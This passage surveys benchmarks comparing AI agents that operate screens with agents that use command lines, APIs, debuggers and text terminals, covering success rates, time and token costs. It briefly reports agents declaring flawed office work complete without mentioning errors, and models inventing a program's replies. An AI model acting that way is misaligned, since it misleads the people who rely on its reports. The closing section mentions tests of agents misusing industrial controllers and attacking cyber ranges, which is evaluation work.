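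A comparison can hold every task fixed and still favour one interface through the choice of tasks. Wei and colleagues wrote the *OpenComputer* tasks for agents that use a screen, and designed each one to be completed through ordinary use of the desktop. Zhou and colleagues removed tasks that depended on one interface and added others for balance, but a collection that starts this way will still contain few tasks that people rarely attempt by hand because they would take hundreds of clicks.

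In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 45 phone tasks in five categories that touchscreens "serve poorly", such as deleting every file of one type, finding the three largest categories of spending, or listing who sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. Command-line agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks and screen agents 22.2% to 33.3%, a gap of 27 to 47 points depending on which two agents are compared.

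Gu and colleagues had three phone users rate 56 candidate tasks and kept the 45 that seemed realistic. But they chose the task categories because commands should do well on them, so the results can't show how large the gap is in everyday phone use.

The agents also ran on different models. The screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while the command-line agents used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3 Codex and MiniMax M2.7. Gu and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the interface rather than the choice of model, but this design can't separate the two because no model was used with both interfaces.

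Their results on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, help show how much the choice of tasks matters. Opus 4.7 using commands scored 71.8% on AndroidWorld, only 2.5 points above GUI-Owl, the best of the three screen agents. On the 45 selected tasks, its lead over GUI-Owl grew to 36 points. MiniMax M2.7 using commands shifted even more, from 12 points behind GUI-Owl on AndroidWorld to 33 points ahead on the selected tasks. The models and interfaces were the same in both cases, so a difference in general ability can't explain the reversal.

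GUI-Owl had extra training on phone tasks, which may have helped it more on AndroidWorld than on unfamiliar requests. However, Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model without that training, also did worse, falling from 57.8% to 22.2%. The selected tasks seem hard for screen agents in general.

The largest gaps were in tasks that combine information from many records. On average, agents using commands scored 52 points higher when they had to total or rank items, and 41 points higher when they had to find items that met several conditions. A database query can do either in one step, while a screen agent has to scroll, remember and calculate. The gap was smaller, about 30 points, for bulk operations such as deleting files, because a screen agent can eventually finish those by tapping repeatedly.

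The command-line agents also had unusual access. They controlled an emulated phone through Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for sending commands to a device, and could read and change its apps' private databases. Android normally protects these databases, so an assistant on an ordinary phone would often have to use the screen or whatever functions an app's developer provides.

There are also tasks that commands can't do. Gu and colleagues tried to write command sequences that would solve each of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and found none for 13, including taking photos, drawing by hand and copying the details of a receipt from an image. They also found none for 16 of the 117 tasks in MobileWorld, a harder set of phone tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 56.4% on MobileWorld through the screen, according to a public leaderboard, and 51.9% with commands in Gu and colleagues' tests. The harnesses differed,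 but the gap is only about five tasks, so it could come entirely from the 16 that can't be done with commands.

The desktop results from Zhou and colleagues also vary greatly with the kind of work. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages. All screen results are for GPT-5.4, and all command-line results are for GPT-5.5.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
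|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Video meetings | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
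| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Engineering and 3D design | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Images and diagrams | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The screen agents' early lead on audio tasks came from missing commands, so it is only weak evidence about whether sound editing is better done through a screen. With the original commands, all the screen agents could add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, and all the command-line agents failed. After the repairs, the command-line agents did better on audio tasks than the screen agents had.

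Command-line agents did better than screen agents on diagrams from the start, even though drawing diagrams seems like visual work. In one task, the agent had to draw a four-page diagram with named shapes and connections. Every command-line agent succeeded, because a diagram file is essentially a list of shapes and the links between them. The screen agents had to place and label each shape with the mouse, and all of them failed. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, the screen agents reached the step limit with most of the diagram still missing.

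Even after the repairs, agents did clearly better through the screen in web browsing, presentations and spreadsheets. The spreadsheet result is surprising because programs can edit cells easily, but it may be another effect of the ban, since the agents couldn't use ordinary spreadsheet code. Agents completed two fewer spreadsheet tasks and three fewer document tasks with the repaired commands than with the originals, differences small enough to be chance.

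### What a stronger model changes

Incomplete commands hurt some models more than others. With the same original commands, GPT-5.5 passed twice as many of the tasks from Zhou and colleagues as GPT-5.4, including 47% of the spreadsheet tasks, of which GPT-5.4 passed none. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised the overall pass rate by 24 points, and repairing the commands then raised it by another 21. Missing commands therefore can't be the only reason GPT-5.4 did so badly. The audit attributed nearly all the command-line failures it examined to missing commands, but it examined only failures by GPT-5.5, which may already have avoided the mistakes that a weaker model makes with a working command.

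Writing free-form code can also be hard for a weaker model. Gu and colleagues compared agents that had only the raw Android command line with agents that also had four simple helper commands for databases and files. The helpers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate on AndroidWorld by 12 to 14 points, depending on the harness. No other model's rate changed by more than 1.4 points. One cause was that an apostrophe in a note can break a shell command unless the agent escapes it correctly, which the helpers did automatically. Codex could reach the same data without the helpers, so the difficulty here came from the form of the programmatic interface, not from missing functions.

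A model can also do better with one interface than its overall ability would suggest. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest of the four models in the browser but the second strongest with free code. On ServiceNow it completed 62.1% of tasks in the browser and 78.5% with code. Testing only Gemini would therefore suggest that screens reduce success considerably, even though Claude Opus 4.6 did no worse in the browser than with code. Such differences may not last. Aggarwal and Welleck cite their earlier *Programming with Pixels*, in which the gap narrowed over successive Claude models.

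## How much more time and money does work through a screen take?

An agent can succeed more often through a screen and still take several times as long. Wei and colleagues, whose tasks Zhou and colleagues later adapted for their 440-task comparison, ran their own test on 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of them through the screen and 67.2% from the command line, where it could write its own scripts as well as use prepared commands. But the average task took 622 seconds through the screen and 141 seconds from the command line. Friction was therefore about −6 points in success and a factor of 4.4 in time.

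GPT-5.4 did the same tasks through the screen in 288 seconds and passed 75.2%, so changing the model saved more than half the time with the same interface. Wei and colleagues noticed two differences in how it worked. It often combined several operations in one step, and it wrote out only its actions, without long reasoning.

### Steps, seconds and tokens

If an agent takes *n* steps, the time for a task is roughly

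T = n × (o + m + s)

where *o* is the time to capture and deliver an observation, *m* is the time the model takes to read it and choose an action, and *s* is the time the software takes to respond. The cost is

C = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

with the tokens added up over all the steps. A screen usually increases *n*, and its screenshots add to the tokens read at each step.

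The number of tokens a model reads grows faster than the number of steps. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the history each time. If every step adds *a* tokens to the history, the model reads about *k* × *a* tokens at step *k*, and about *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 over a task of *n* steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports this quadratic growth in the cost of an agent built on OpenAI's o3. It also reports that late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had more to read.

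### Forty rows, four ways

Suppose a price list has 40 rows, and the agent has to enter each price plus 10% in the next column. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- The model usually takes 8 seconds to respond, and the software and screenshot take another 2.
- The instructions take 2,000 tokens and each screenshot takes 1,500. The harness keeps the full history.
- A million tokens cost $3 to read and $15 to write, with no discount for repeated text.
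- A single click or keystroke takes 100 written tokens. A batch covering ten rows takes 1,000 and lasts 30 seconds in all. The fill-down batch takes 200.
- The script agent looks at the file, runs a short script and reads the result. Each of these steps adds 500 tokens to the history, 200 of them written by the model.

Every method ends with a request in which the model checks the result.

| Method | Requests | Time | Tokens read | Cost |
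|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, one action per request | 82 | 13 min 40 s | 5.6 million | $16.92 |
| Screen, ten rows per batch | 5 | 2 min 10 s | 42,500 | $0.19 |
| Screen, one formula filled down | 2 | 20 s | 8,700 | $0.03 |
| Script | 3 | 30 s | 7,500 | $0.03 |

Nearly all of the $16.92 pays for rereading old screenshots. The cost would fall to $2.70 if the harness kept only the three latest screenshots, or to about $2.20 if it kept them all but the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for repeated input.

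The third method works through the screen and costs no more than the script, because spreadsheets have a command for filling a column. A web form that accepts one record at a time has no such command, so an agent has to repeat the same clicks for every record. How much a screen slows bulk work therefore depends on whether the program has a bulk command and whether the agent uses it.

Agents don't always use the fastest method. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra clean up a column of film titles five times, and every attempt received full credit. In the longest attempt, the agent entered formulas for successive rows separately, which took seven batches of actions and 97 seconds. In the shortest, it selected the whole column, entered one formula and saved, which took two batches and 40 seconds.

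### Where the seconds go

*cua-speedrun*, the benchmark that Aggarwal and colleagues published in September 2026, runs every agent on identical virtual machines and measures the agent's time separately from the computer's. On 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8%, counting partial credit, and took an average of 89.5 seconds per task. The model ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much it thinks before it acts. It used about six batches of actions per task, and each batch took about 13 seconds of agent time, mostly spent on the model, plus a little over 2 seconds for the computer to carry out the actions and return a screenshot.

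The balance was similar in 2025, when agents were much slower. Abhyankar and colleagues timed one agent that took over 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account. Across applications, it spent 76% to 96% of its time on model calls to plan and review its actions.

The model accounts for most of the time a task takes, so a faster connection to the screen can save little. Aggarwal and colleagues built one that returned a screenshot within 30 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual 2 to 3 seconds. The computer's processing time fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0 and its cost from $0.53 to $0.91. Screenshots now arrived before the program had reacted. For example, after opening a Save As dialog, Astra received a screenshot without the dialog and spent 5.8 seconds getting another. An agent could avoid this by waiting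 a tenth of a second, but the researchers found that current models don't time their waits well.

Reducing the number of requests by batching actions helps more. When Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, had to process a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183. Batching doesn't always save time, though, as it made Kimi K3 slower at one reasoning setting and faster at two others. More reasoning can also save time by preventing useless steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 2.6 times as many tokens at medium effort as at low effort, but it made far fewer model calls. Its time fell from 492 seconds to 268, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%.

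Agents can choose more actions from a single screenshot in some programs than in others. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a short sequence of actions by hand for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, then grouped the actions that could be chosen from the same screenshot. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions but only 4.5 groups. Chrome tasks averaged 5.8 actions but still needed 4.3 groups, because a click often opens a new page that the agent has to see before continuing.

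Agents that work through a screen are no longer slow by human standards. In the published human results for OSWorld, people took about 112 seconds per task and succeeded on 72% of tasks. Astra was faster and more successful, although the human figures cover all 369 original tasks and Astra's cover only 50. The difference in time is much larger on long tasks. A skilled person takes a median of roughly 1.6 hours on a task from *OSWorld 2.0*. Astra at high effort averaged 15 minutes on 52 of these tasks but often left work unfinished, scoring 75.0% with partial credit. The time advantage is smaller for slower models. Kimi K3 at its maximum effort took 80 minutes and scored 28.5%.

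The choice of model also greatly affects cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and Astra at its highest effort both scored 91.6% on the shorter tasks in 127 seconds, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71. Since all these agents used the screen, *cua-speedrun* can't show how much a programmatic interface would have saved.

### Office work with and without the browser

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compares costs between interfaces using recent models. The firm wrote 52 tasks in which an agent receives a short brief and some files, then edits the files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

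The agents had 17 tools. Fifteen operated the browser, one ran several browser actions in a single call, and one ended the task. The agents received no text from inside the documents and no accessibility tree, and they had no direct access to the files. They also couldn't read cell values from the page's source, because Office draws much of its interface as an image.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the top models on browser use.

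It then gave the models the same briefs and files but no browser. The models could run code, view images and end the task. A few briefs still mentioned Office actions such as cutting with Ctrl+X, which might have slightly disadvantaged the code agents.

| Measure | Browser | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the top models | 97–98% | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Cost per attempt, GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
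| Cost per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

Terra costs about twice as much when it works through a screen as when it uses code, and Opus costs about three times as much. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also cost about twice as much through a screen.

The savings were larger on 25 long banking tasks, each with a median of ten source files. Code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna, so the browser cost about 5 and 10 times as much, respectively. For Terra, the browser cost about twice as much as code on the shorter tasks. We would expect this ratio to rise on longer tasks because tokens grow quadratically, but the banking tasks also involve more reading, which is particularly slow through a screen because the agent has to open each file and scroll through it.

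Unlike Aggarwal and colleagues, Artificial Analysis calculates "time per task" by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its writing speed, which gives 1.9 minutes for Terra and 7.8 for Opus. These figures aren't the actual duration of the runs, so they can't show how much the browser slowed the agents.

The firm also traced why seven models lost points. Misread values accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's losses. Five of the models, including Terra and Opus, lost nothing to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Unlike in the older failures described earlier, most of these models could operate the screen reliably on these tasks but sometimes misread it. An agent that reads a cell through code gets the exact value, which may explain part of the 2 to 3 points gained.

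Agents rarely reported these errors. They were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Running a task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

These hidden errors could cost an office more than the extra tokens. The browser adds about 8 cents to a Terra attempt, enough to pay an employee earning $30 an hour for about ten seconds of checking. At least for short tasks, a programmatic interface that let the employee skip even one minute of checking would save more in wages than in model fees.

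### How a ratio reaches 45

Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* reports a much larger ratio. Reflex makes a framework for building web applications and had an interest in the result, since it was promoting a new feature that automatically creates an API from an application's buttons and forms. Its *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown* details the test, and the company has published the code.

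The test is one task in an administration panel built with Reflex. The agent has to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, find that customer's latest pending order, accept all their pending reviews and mark the order as delivered. Claude Sonnet did this three times through the screen and five times through the API.

| Average per run | Screen | API | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
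| Tokens read | 550,976 | 12,151 | 45 |
| Tokens written | 37,962 | 934 | 41 |
| Time | 1,003 s | 19.7 s | 51 |

The "45 times" is a ratio of tokens read. At the token prices assumed for the price list, the ratio in dollars would be 44. The screen agent read more tokens because it took 6.6 times as many steps and read 6.8 times as many tokens at each step, about 10,400 compared with 1,500. It was also slower, because it needed more steps and each one took 19 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for each API call.

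Both factors were especially large in this test. The API could filter reviews by customer and status, so one call returned just the reviews the agent needed. Through the screen, the agent had to look through several pages of reviews. The test used only one browser tool, browser-use 0.12, and Reflex notes that other screen agents might behave differently. The three screen runs also varied widely, using from 407,000 to 751,000 tokens.

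The two agents also received different prompts. Given the same short description as the API agent, the screen agent accepted one of the four reviews and never looked at the next page. Reflex then gave it a 14-step walkthrough naming the menus and fields to use. The comparison of time and cost therefore does not reflect the screen agent's failure to finish the task without this help.

The task also required almost no thought beyond operating the software. Work that takes the same time through either interface reduces the ratio. If the agent also had to spend ten minutes analysing the customer's complaint, the total times would be 1,603 and 620 seconds, and the ratio would fall from 51 to 2.6. The office tasks involve more of this shared work, which may be one reason their cost ratios were only 2 to 3. A ratio of 45 is plausible for looking up and changing a few records through a well-designed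 API, but a poor estimate for office work in general.

### When the delay matters

The delay adds up when an agent has many tasks to do. At the speeds that Wei and colleagues measured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need about seven days to do 1,000 tasks one after another through the screen, and a day and a half from the command line. If the tasks are independent, an organisation can shorten the wait by running many agents at once, but it has to pay for more machines. Some programs also allow only one session per account, and some tasks have to be done in order. On phone tasks that involve many records, the command-line agents that Gu and colleagues tested took about half as many steps as their screen agents, though the two groups used different models.

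Live systems are harder to speed up by adding agents. If an agent looks at the screen every 15 seconds, an alarm or a customer's reply can wait up to 15 seconds before the model receives it. A programmatic interface shortens the delay, but the model still needs time to respond. A machine that must stop within half a second needs conventional automation instead of a language model, because even the 2.5 seconds per call in Reflex's test would be too slow.

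The delay may not matter for unattended work. At 15 minutes per task, Astra could attempt about 31 of the long OSWorld 2.0 tasks in an eight-hour night, while a skilled person would finish about five in a working day. If a faster interface let the agent finish at two in the morning instead of six, it would make no difference to someone who reads the results at nine. A cheaper interface would still be worth having, because the night's work would cost about $230 at the $7.39 per task that Aggarwal and colleagues recorded. A more accurate interface would also be worth having, because nobody would be watching when the agent misread a figure and reported the job as done.

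## Do interactive debuggers and legacy consoles hold agents back?

Unlike a one-shot command, an interactive text program may stop halfway and wait for an answer, keep track of earlier commands, redraw the whole screen after every keystroke, or keep running until somebody stops it. An agent that handles one-shot commands well can fail when a program does any of these things, even though the agent never has to look at a picture or move a mouse.

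### One bug, two ways to find it

Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *debug-gym*, Microsoft's test environment for debugging agents. A Python program is meant to load a table of Titanic passengers and print the median fare, but it crashes at line 10, which refers to a column called "Price" that the table doesn't have.

An agent that can only run one-shot commands could fix this easily. Each command starts afresh and leaves behind only its output and any files it changed. The agent would run the program, read the error, and run a second command that loads the table and prints the column names. It would see that one of them is "prix", correct line 10, and run the program again.

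With pdb, Python's standard debugger, the agent can pause the program just before the faulty line and look inside it.

| The agent types | What happens |
|---|---|
| b 10 | pdb marks line 10 as a stopping point |
| c | The program runs to line 10 and pauses, with the passenger table in memory |
| p df.columns | pdb prints the column names, including "prix" |

The agent then corrects the line, and the program prints a median of 14.4542.

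This session fails if the harness runs every command in a new process. The agent starts pdb, which prints a prompt and waits for input. It receives none, so it either quits or hangs until the harness kills it. When the agent then sends "p df.columns", the line goes to the shell, the program that runs ordinary commands, which returns an error because there is no command called "p". The agent needs a *persistent session*, in which the harness keeps the program running between requests and passes each new line to it.

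The debugger has no real advantage for this bug. It becomes useful when a program takes a long time to reach the point the agent wants to inspect. If the table took ten minutes to build, an agent using one-shot commands might have to wait another ten minutes each time it had a new question. With a debugger, it could pause the program once and check each value it needed.

In *Linglong Agent Service*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) compared one-shot calls with a persistent terminal, using fixed scripts in place of a model so that a model's mistakes couldn't affect the results. One-shot calls failed all four trials of every task that depended on something held inside a running program, such as a debugger session or an open database session. Two of the failures produced no error message, because the script saved its file in the wrong folder in one and saved an empty file in the other. Only the persistent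 terminal completed these tasks. One-shot calls succeeded whenever a file, a database or a network port could hold the information instead.

An agent that knows all its debugger commands in advance can also send them together in one call. Zhang and Jiang timed such a sequence at 29 milliseconds, compared with 573 milliseconds in a persistent terminal. But the agent then can't use the output of one command to choose the next, which is the main reason to use a debugger.

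### Knowing when a program has finished

A harness can easily detect when an ordinary command ends, but an interactive program that has finished a step just prints another prompt, so the harness has to work out from the text whether the program is waiting or still busy. In tests by Zhang and Jiang, a six-round debugger session took 2.5 seconds when the terminal software used its default rule to decide this, and 0.5 seconds when the script specified which prompt to expect. Entering a program with an unrecognised prompt typically took six seconds. Most of these delays are short compared with the time a model takes to choose its next action, so they slow agents down without necessarily making them fail.

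Misjudging what is running can cause more damage. In one test from *RECEIPT* (2026), an agent in Codex CLI on Windows started a command that needed 100 seconds. The command died within 14 seconds, but the agent reported that it was still running.

Agents can also lose track of which computer they are using. People often log in to one computer, or host, and from there to a second, all in the same window. On one such chain, Zhang and Jiang's scripts saved a file on the wrong host in all eight trials, although the prompt looked normal and the file's contents were correct. A model might have been more suspicious than a script, but everything on the screen would have looked right.

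Many harnesses avoid interactive programs where they can. The one described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) automatically confirms the prompts of some installation tools and kills any command that prints nothing for 60 seconds. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a training environment, tells agents to choose non-interactive options, which rules out the text editor vim. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) offers a more general solution by letting the agent send keys to a terminal, read its screen and open another terminal. In principle, these three actions let the agent operate almost any text program without a tool built for it.

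### Screens made of characters

Full-screen text programs are harder for agents to read than a debugger's prompts. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file manager in which J moves the selection down and Enter opens the selected file. The program only draws a grid of characters, with the selected row in inverted colours, so the agent or its harness has to find that row and compare screens to see whether a key had any effect. A graphical program with an accessibility tree can report which row is selected.

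The exit code, a number that ordinary commands return to indicate whether they succeeded, is also unreliable for full-screen programs. When Peng and colleagues ran 197 of these programs automatically, they recorded 1,033 apparent crashes, but only 179 were real faults in the programs. Many of the rest came from the testing equipment or from programs that had closed normally.

Even so, a current model can operate such programs well. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 84 tasks for 15 full-screen text programs and allowed only keyboard input. DeepSeek V4 Pro received each screen as plain text, without colours, and had no access to the files or the source code. It passed 82.9% of its attempts, while six experienced terminal users passed 76.4% on their first try.

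The model and the people had trouble with different tasks. Arrow keys and other navigation made up 42% of the people's key presses but only 14% of the model's. The model relied more on typing text and letter commands. Hu and colleagues didn't give the model the same tasks through a programmatic interface, so these results can't measure friction. They do show that an interface that keeps state and redraws the screen needn't stop a model with a suitable harness.

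### Special tools for agents

In 2024, agents struggled even with the ordinary command line. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models are a new kind of software user and need interfaces designed for them. They called such a design an *agent-computer interface*. Theirs had simple search commands, a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.

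They compared it with a plain Linux shell on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported bugs from real Python projects. An agent passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. All the results below are for GPT-4 Turbo. The worked example is a full record of an earlier successful repair.

| Interface | With a worked example | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% | 7.3% |

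The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points comes from comparing SWE-agent, which was given a worked example, to the shell, which was not. The gain is 7 points when both have the example and 9 when neither does.

One of their experiments shows how a design that suits people can hurt an agent's performance. The researchers tried a search tool modelled on human code editors, which displayed one match at a time. The agent tended to go through every match and use up its budget. It solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool and 18.0% with a tool that listed all the matches together. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about pagers, which show a long file one screenful at a time. A person can easily press a key repeatedly, but for an agent each press can require another request to the model.

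Both interfaces in that comparison were programmatic. *EnIGMA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, extended the idea to interactive programs. It gave agents a debugger and a tool for connecting to servers, and tested them on 390 capture-the-flag challenges from four benchmarks. In these security puzzles, a solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. According to the paper, the new tools and interfaces "substantially improve" the agent's performance, and the agent achieved the best results to date on three of the benchmarks. That gain comes from all the additions together, and the debugger's contribution could be smaller. The paper also reports that models sometimes invented a program's replies instead of interacting with it.

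In *debug-gym*, Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of adding only a debugger. Their basic agent could read files, edit them and run the project's tests. A second version also had the debugger, pdb, from the start, and a third received it only after five attempted edits. These are the shares of SWE-bench Lite tasks each version solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
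|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The debugger helped Claude and the reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini a great deal, but GPT-4o did slightly worse when it had the debugger from the start. On short programming exercises, the debugger made little difference to the strongest models' scores and lowered GPT-4o's from 76.4% to 69.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models hadn't learned to debug step by step well because their training data contained few records of people doing it.

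The large gains are weaker evidence for debuggers than they look, because the basic agent had no shell. To see a variable's value, it had to add a print statement to the program, which used one of its ten permitted edits. With pdb, the agent could run any Python expression. The experiment shows that looking inside a running program helps, but an agent with a shell can also do that by writing a short test script.

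### Debugger or shell?

In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) replaced the shell with the debugger instead of adding the debugger to it. They gave two open-weight models the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the same kind of bugs, and ran each combination three times. They kept the model, prompts, limits and other tools the same.

| Model | Shell | Debugger instead of shell | Both |
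|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Removing the shell lowered success by 7 points for one model and 16 for the other. It also roughly doubled the tokens GPT-OSS used per solved task but hardly changed Nemotron's token use. Adding the debugger to the shell raised success by less than 1.5 points.

The debugger also didn't seem to help agents solve a distinct class of bugs that they missed with the shell. With two shell attempts, Nemotron solved 62.7% of tasks at least once and GPT-OSS solved 64.7%. With one shell attempt and one debugger attempt, both models solved only about 60%.

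This is the closest thing to a matched comparison for debuggers, but the debugger agent had to inspect the program before it could edit anything, and the shell agent didn't. The models may also have had much more training with shells than with debuggers, which Magnuson and colleagues list as an important unknown.

Magnuson and colleagues' pilot study is another reason for caution. In single runs, its debugger agents solved 57.0% of tasks with Nemotron and 52.2% with GPT-OSS, 7 and 12 points more than in the main study. The researchers warn that single runs are noisy. But the three runs in the main study had standard deviations of only about one point, so the gap seems more likely to come from a change in the setup than from chance. If so, the size of the debugger's disadvantage depends heavily on details of the harness.

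Stronger models need even less help with simple bugs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in short Python programs and asked three recent models to find them. From the source code alone, the models found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults. When the researchers rewrote the programs to be harder to follow without changing their behavior, the models still found at least 96.7%. Telling the models to run the program and use a debugger raised Luna 6's score on the rewritten programs from 96.7% to 98.8% and Qwen 3.8's from 97.9% to 99.2%. Across the three models, this instruction multiplied token use by 15 to 27 and cost by 3.4 to 5.

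When the tools were optional, the models used the interactive debugger in no more than 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. They more often ran a short test script or read the code, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But half of the original programs had fewer than about a dozen lines, and the scores were so close to 100% that no tool could have raised them much. A bug that depends on how a large system behaves over several minutes would test a debugger better.

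*DebugHarness* (2026) tested an agent on harder cases: security flaws in C and C++ programs, where the cause may lie far from the crash. The agent fixed 89.5% of the flaws with its full set of debugging tools and 77.0% without the debugger. It used DeepSeek-V3.2, and a newer model might need the debugger less.

The interface between the agent and the debugger also matters. Daxerer and colleagues cite InspectCoder, an earlier system that uses a layer of software between the model and pdb to track the session. Without that layer, its repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) also reports gains of 7.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.2% with GPT-4o from a debugging interface designed for agents. Most of the evidence for special debugging tools comes from older models like these.

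Current coding agents therefore seem to need a persistent terminal more than a special tool for each program. A dedicated debugger is probably still useful for compiled programs and for faults that appear only in a running process. In the graphics-debugging tasks described earlier, however, the command-line agents did badly mainly because they lacked suitable commands.

Terminal work can be hard for agents even when they have a good terminal. *TerminalWorld* (2026) took its tasks from recordings of people at work, and the best of eight models solved 62.5% of them. The choice of harness mostly changed the cost and had little effect on how many tasks agents solved.

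### Mainframe terminals

Many banks, insurers and public offices keep central records on mainframes, large computers that staff often use through text screens. On IBM's widely used 3270 terminals and the programs that now imitate them, a typical screen is a form of 24 lines by 80 characters. A clerk enters a short code to open the form, fills in the fields, and presses Enter or a numbered function key to send the whole form at once.

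Parts of this design should suit an agent. The data the mainframe sends to the terminal marks which fields accept typing, so a harness can pass this on as text. The keyboard normally stays locked while the mainframe works, which makes it easier to tell when the next screen is ready. The agent also needs fewer steps than in a program that reacts to every key, because the terminal sends a whole form at a time.

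Finding out what to type may be the bigger problem. A screen may show only a blank line for a four-letter code that staff learned in training. Organisations use different abbreviations and often keep their manuals private, so a model is unlikely to have seen either.

Matched comparisons for mainframe terminals are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest evidence is DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 82.9% in the tests by Hu and colleagues. However, all the programs in those tests dated from 2026, and Hu and colleagues chose only ones whose essential operations a user could discover on the screen. Many mainframe applications would not meet that requirement, so the same model would probably do worse on them, at least without a manual.

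A useful test would have one model make the same change to a customer's record through the terminal and through an API to the same system, with and without the manual. If the model failed through the terminal only when it had no manual, the cause would be unfamiliar codes. If it failed even with the manual, the terminal itself would be the more likely cause. The same reasoning applies to other old business systems, where either problem could cause a low score.

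### Industrial control systems

Factory operators usually control machines through touchscreen panels. According to *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), these panels typically have deep menus, which take time to navigate and may require extra training. The paper's system bypasses the panel by using a language model to turn an operator's request into machine commands, which it sends through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. Because the model never uses the panel, the system can't show how well an agent would operate one.

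*PLCBench* (2026) tests whether agents can misuse programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run motors and valves in industry. It distinguishes problems with the interface from problems with the physical process. Five models worked with four commercial controllers and four industrial processes, and reached the intended physical effect in 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%). Every pairing of controller and process had at least one successful attempt.

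Some attempts failed because the agent never learned to work with the controller's interface. In others, the agent learned the interface but couldn't use it to produce the intended effect. Giving agents fuller readings from the process raised success at this second stage from 44.2% to 64.0%, so limited information caused part of the difficulty. The agents used the controllers' native interfaces rather than an operator's panel, so these results are evidence more about unfamiliar equipment and limited information than about screens made for people.

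The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete an attack on practice networks called cyber ranges, one of which, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at the industrial part. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 didn't complete the range either.

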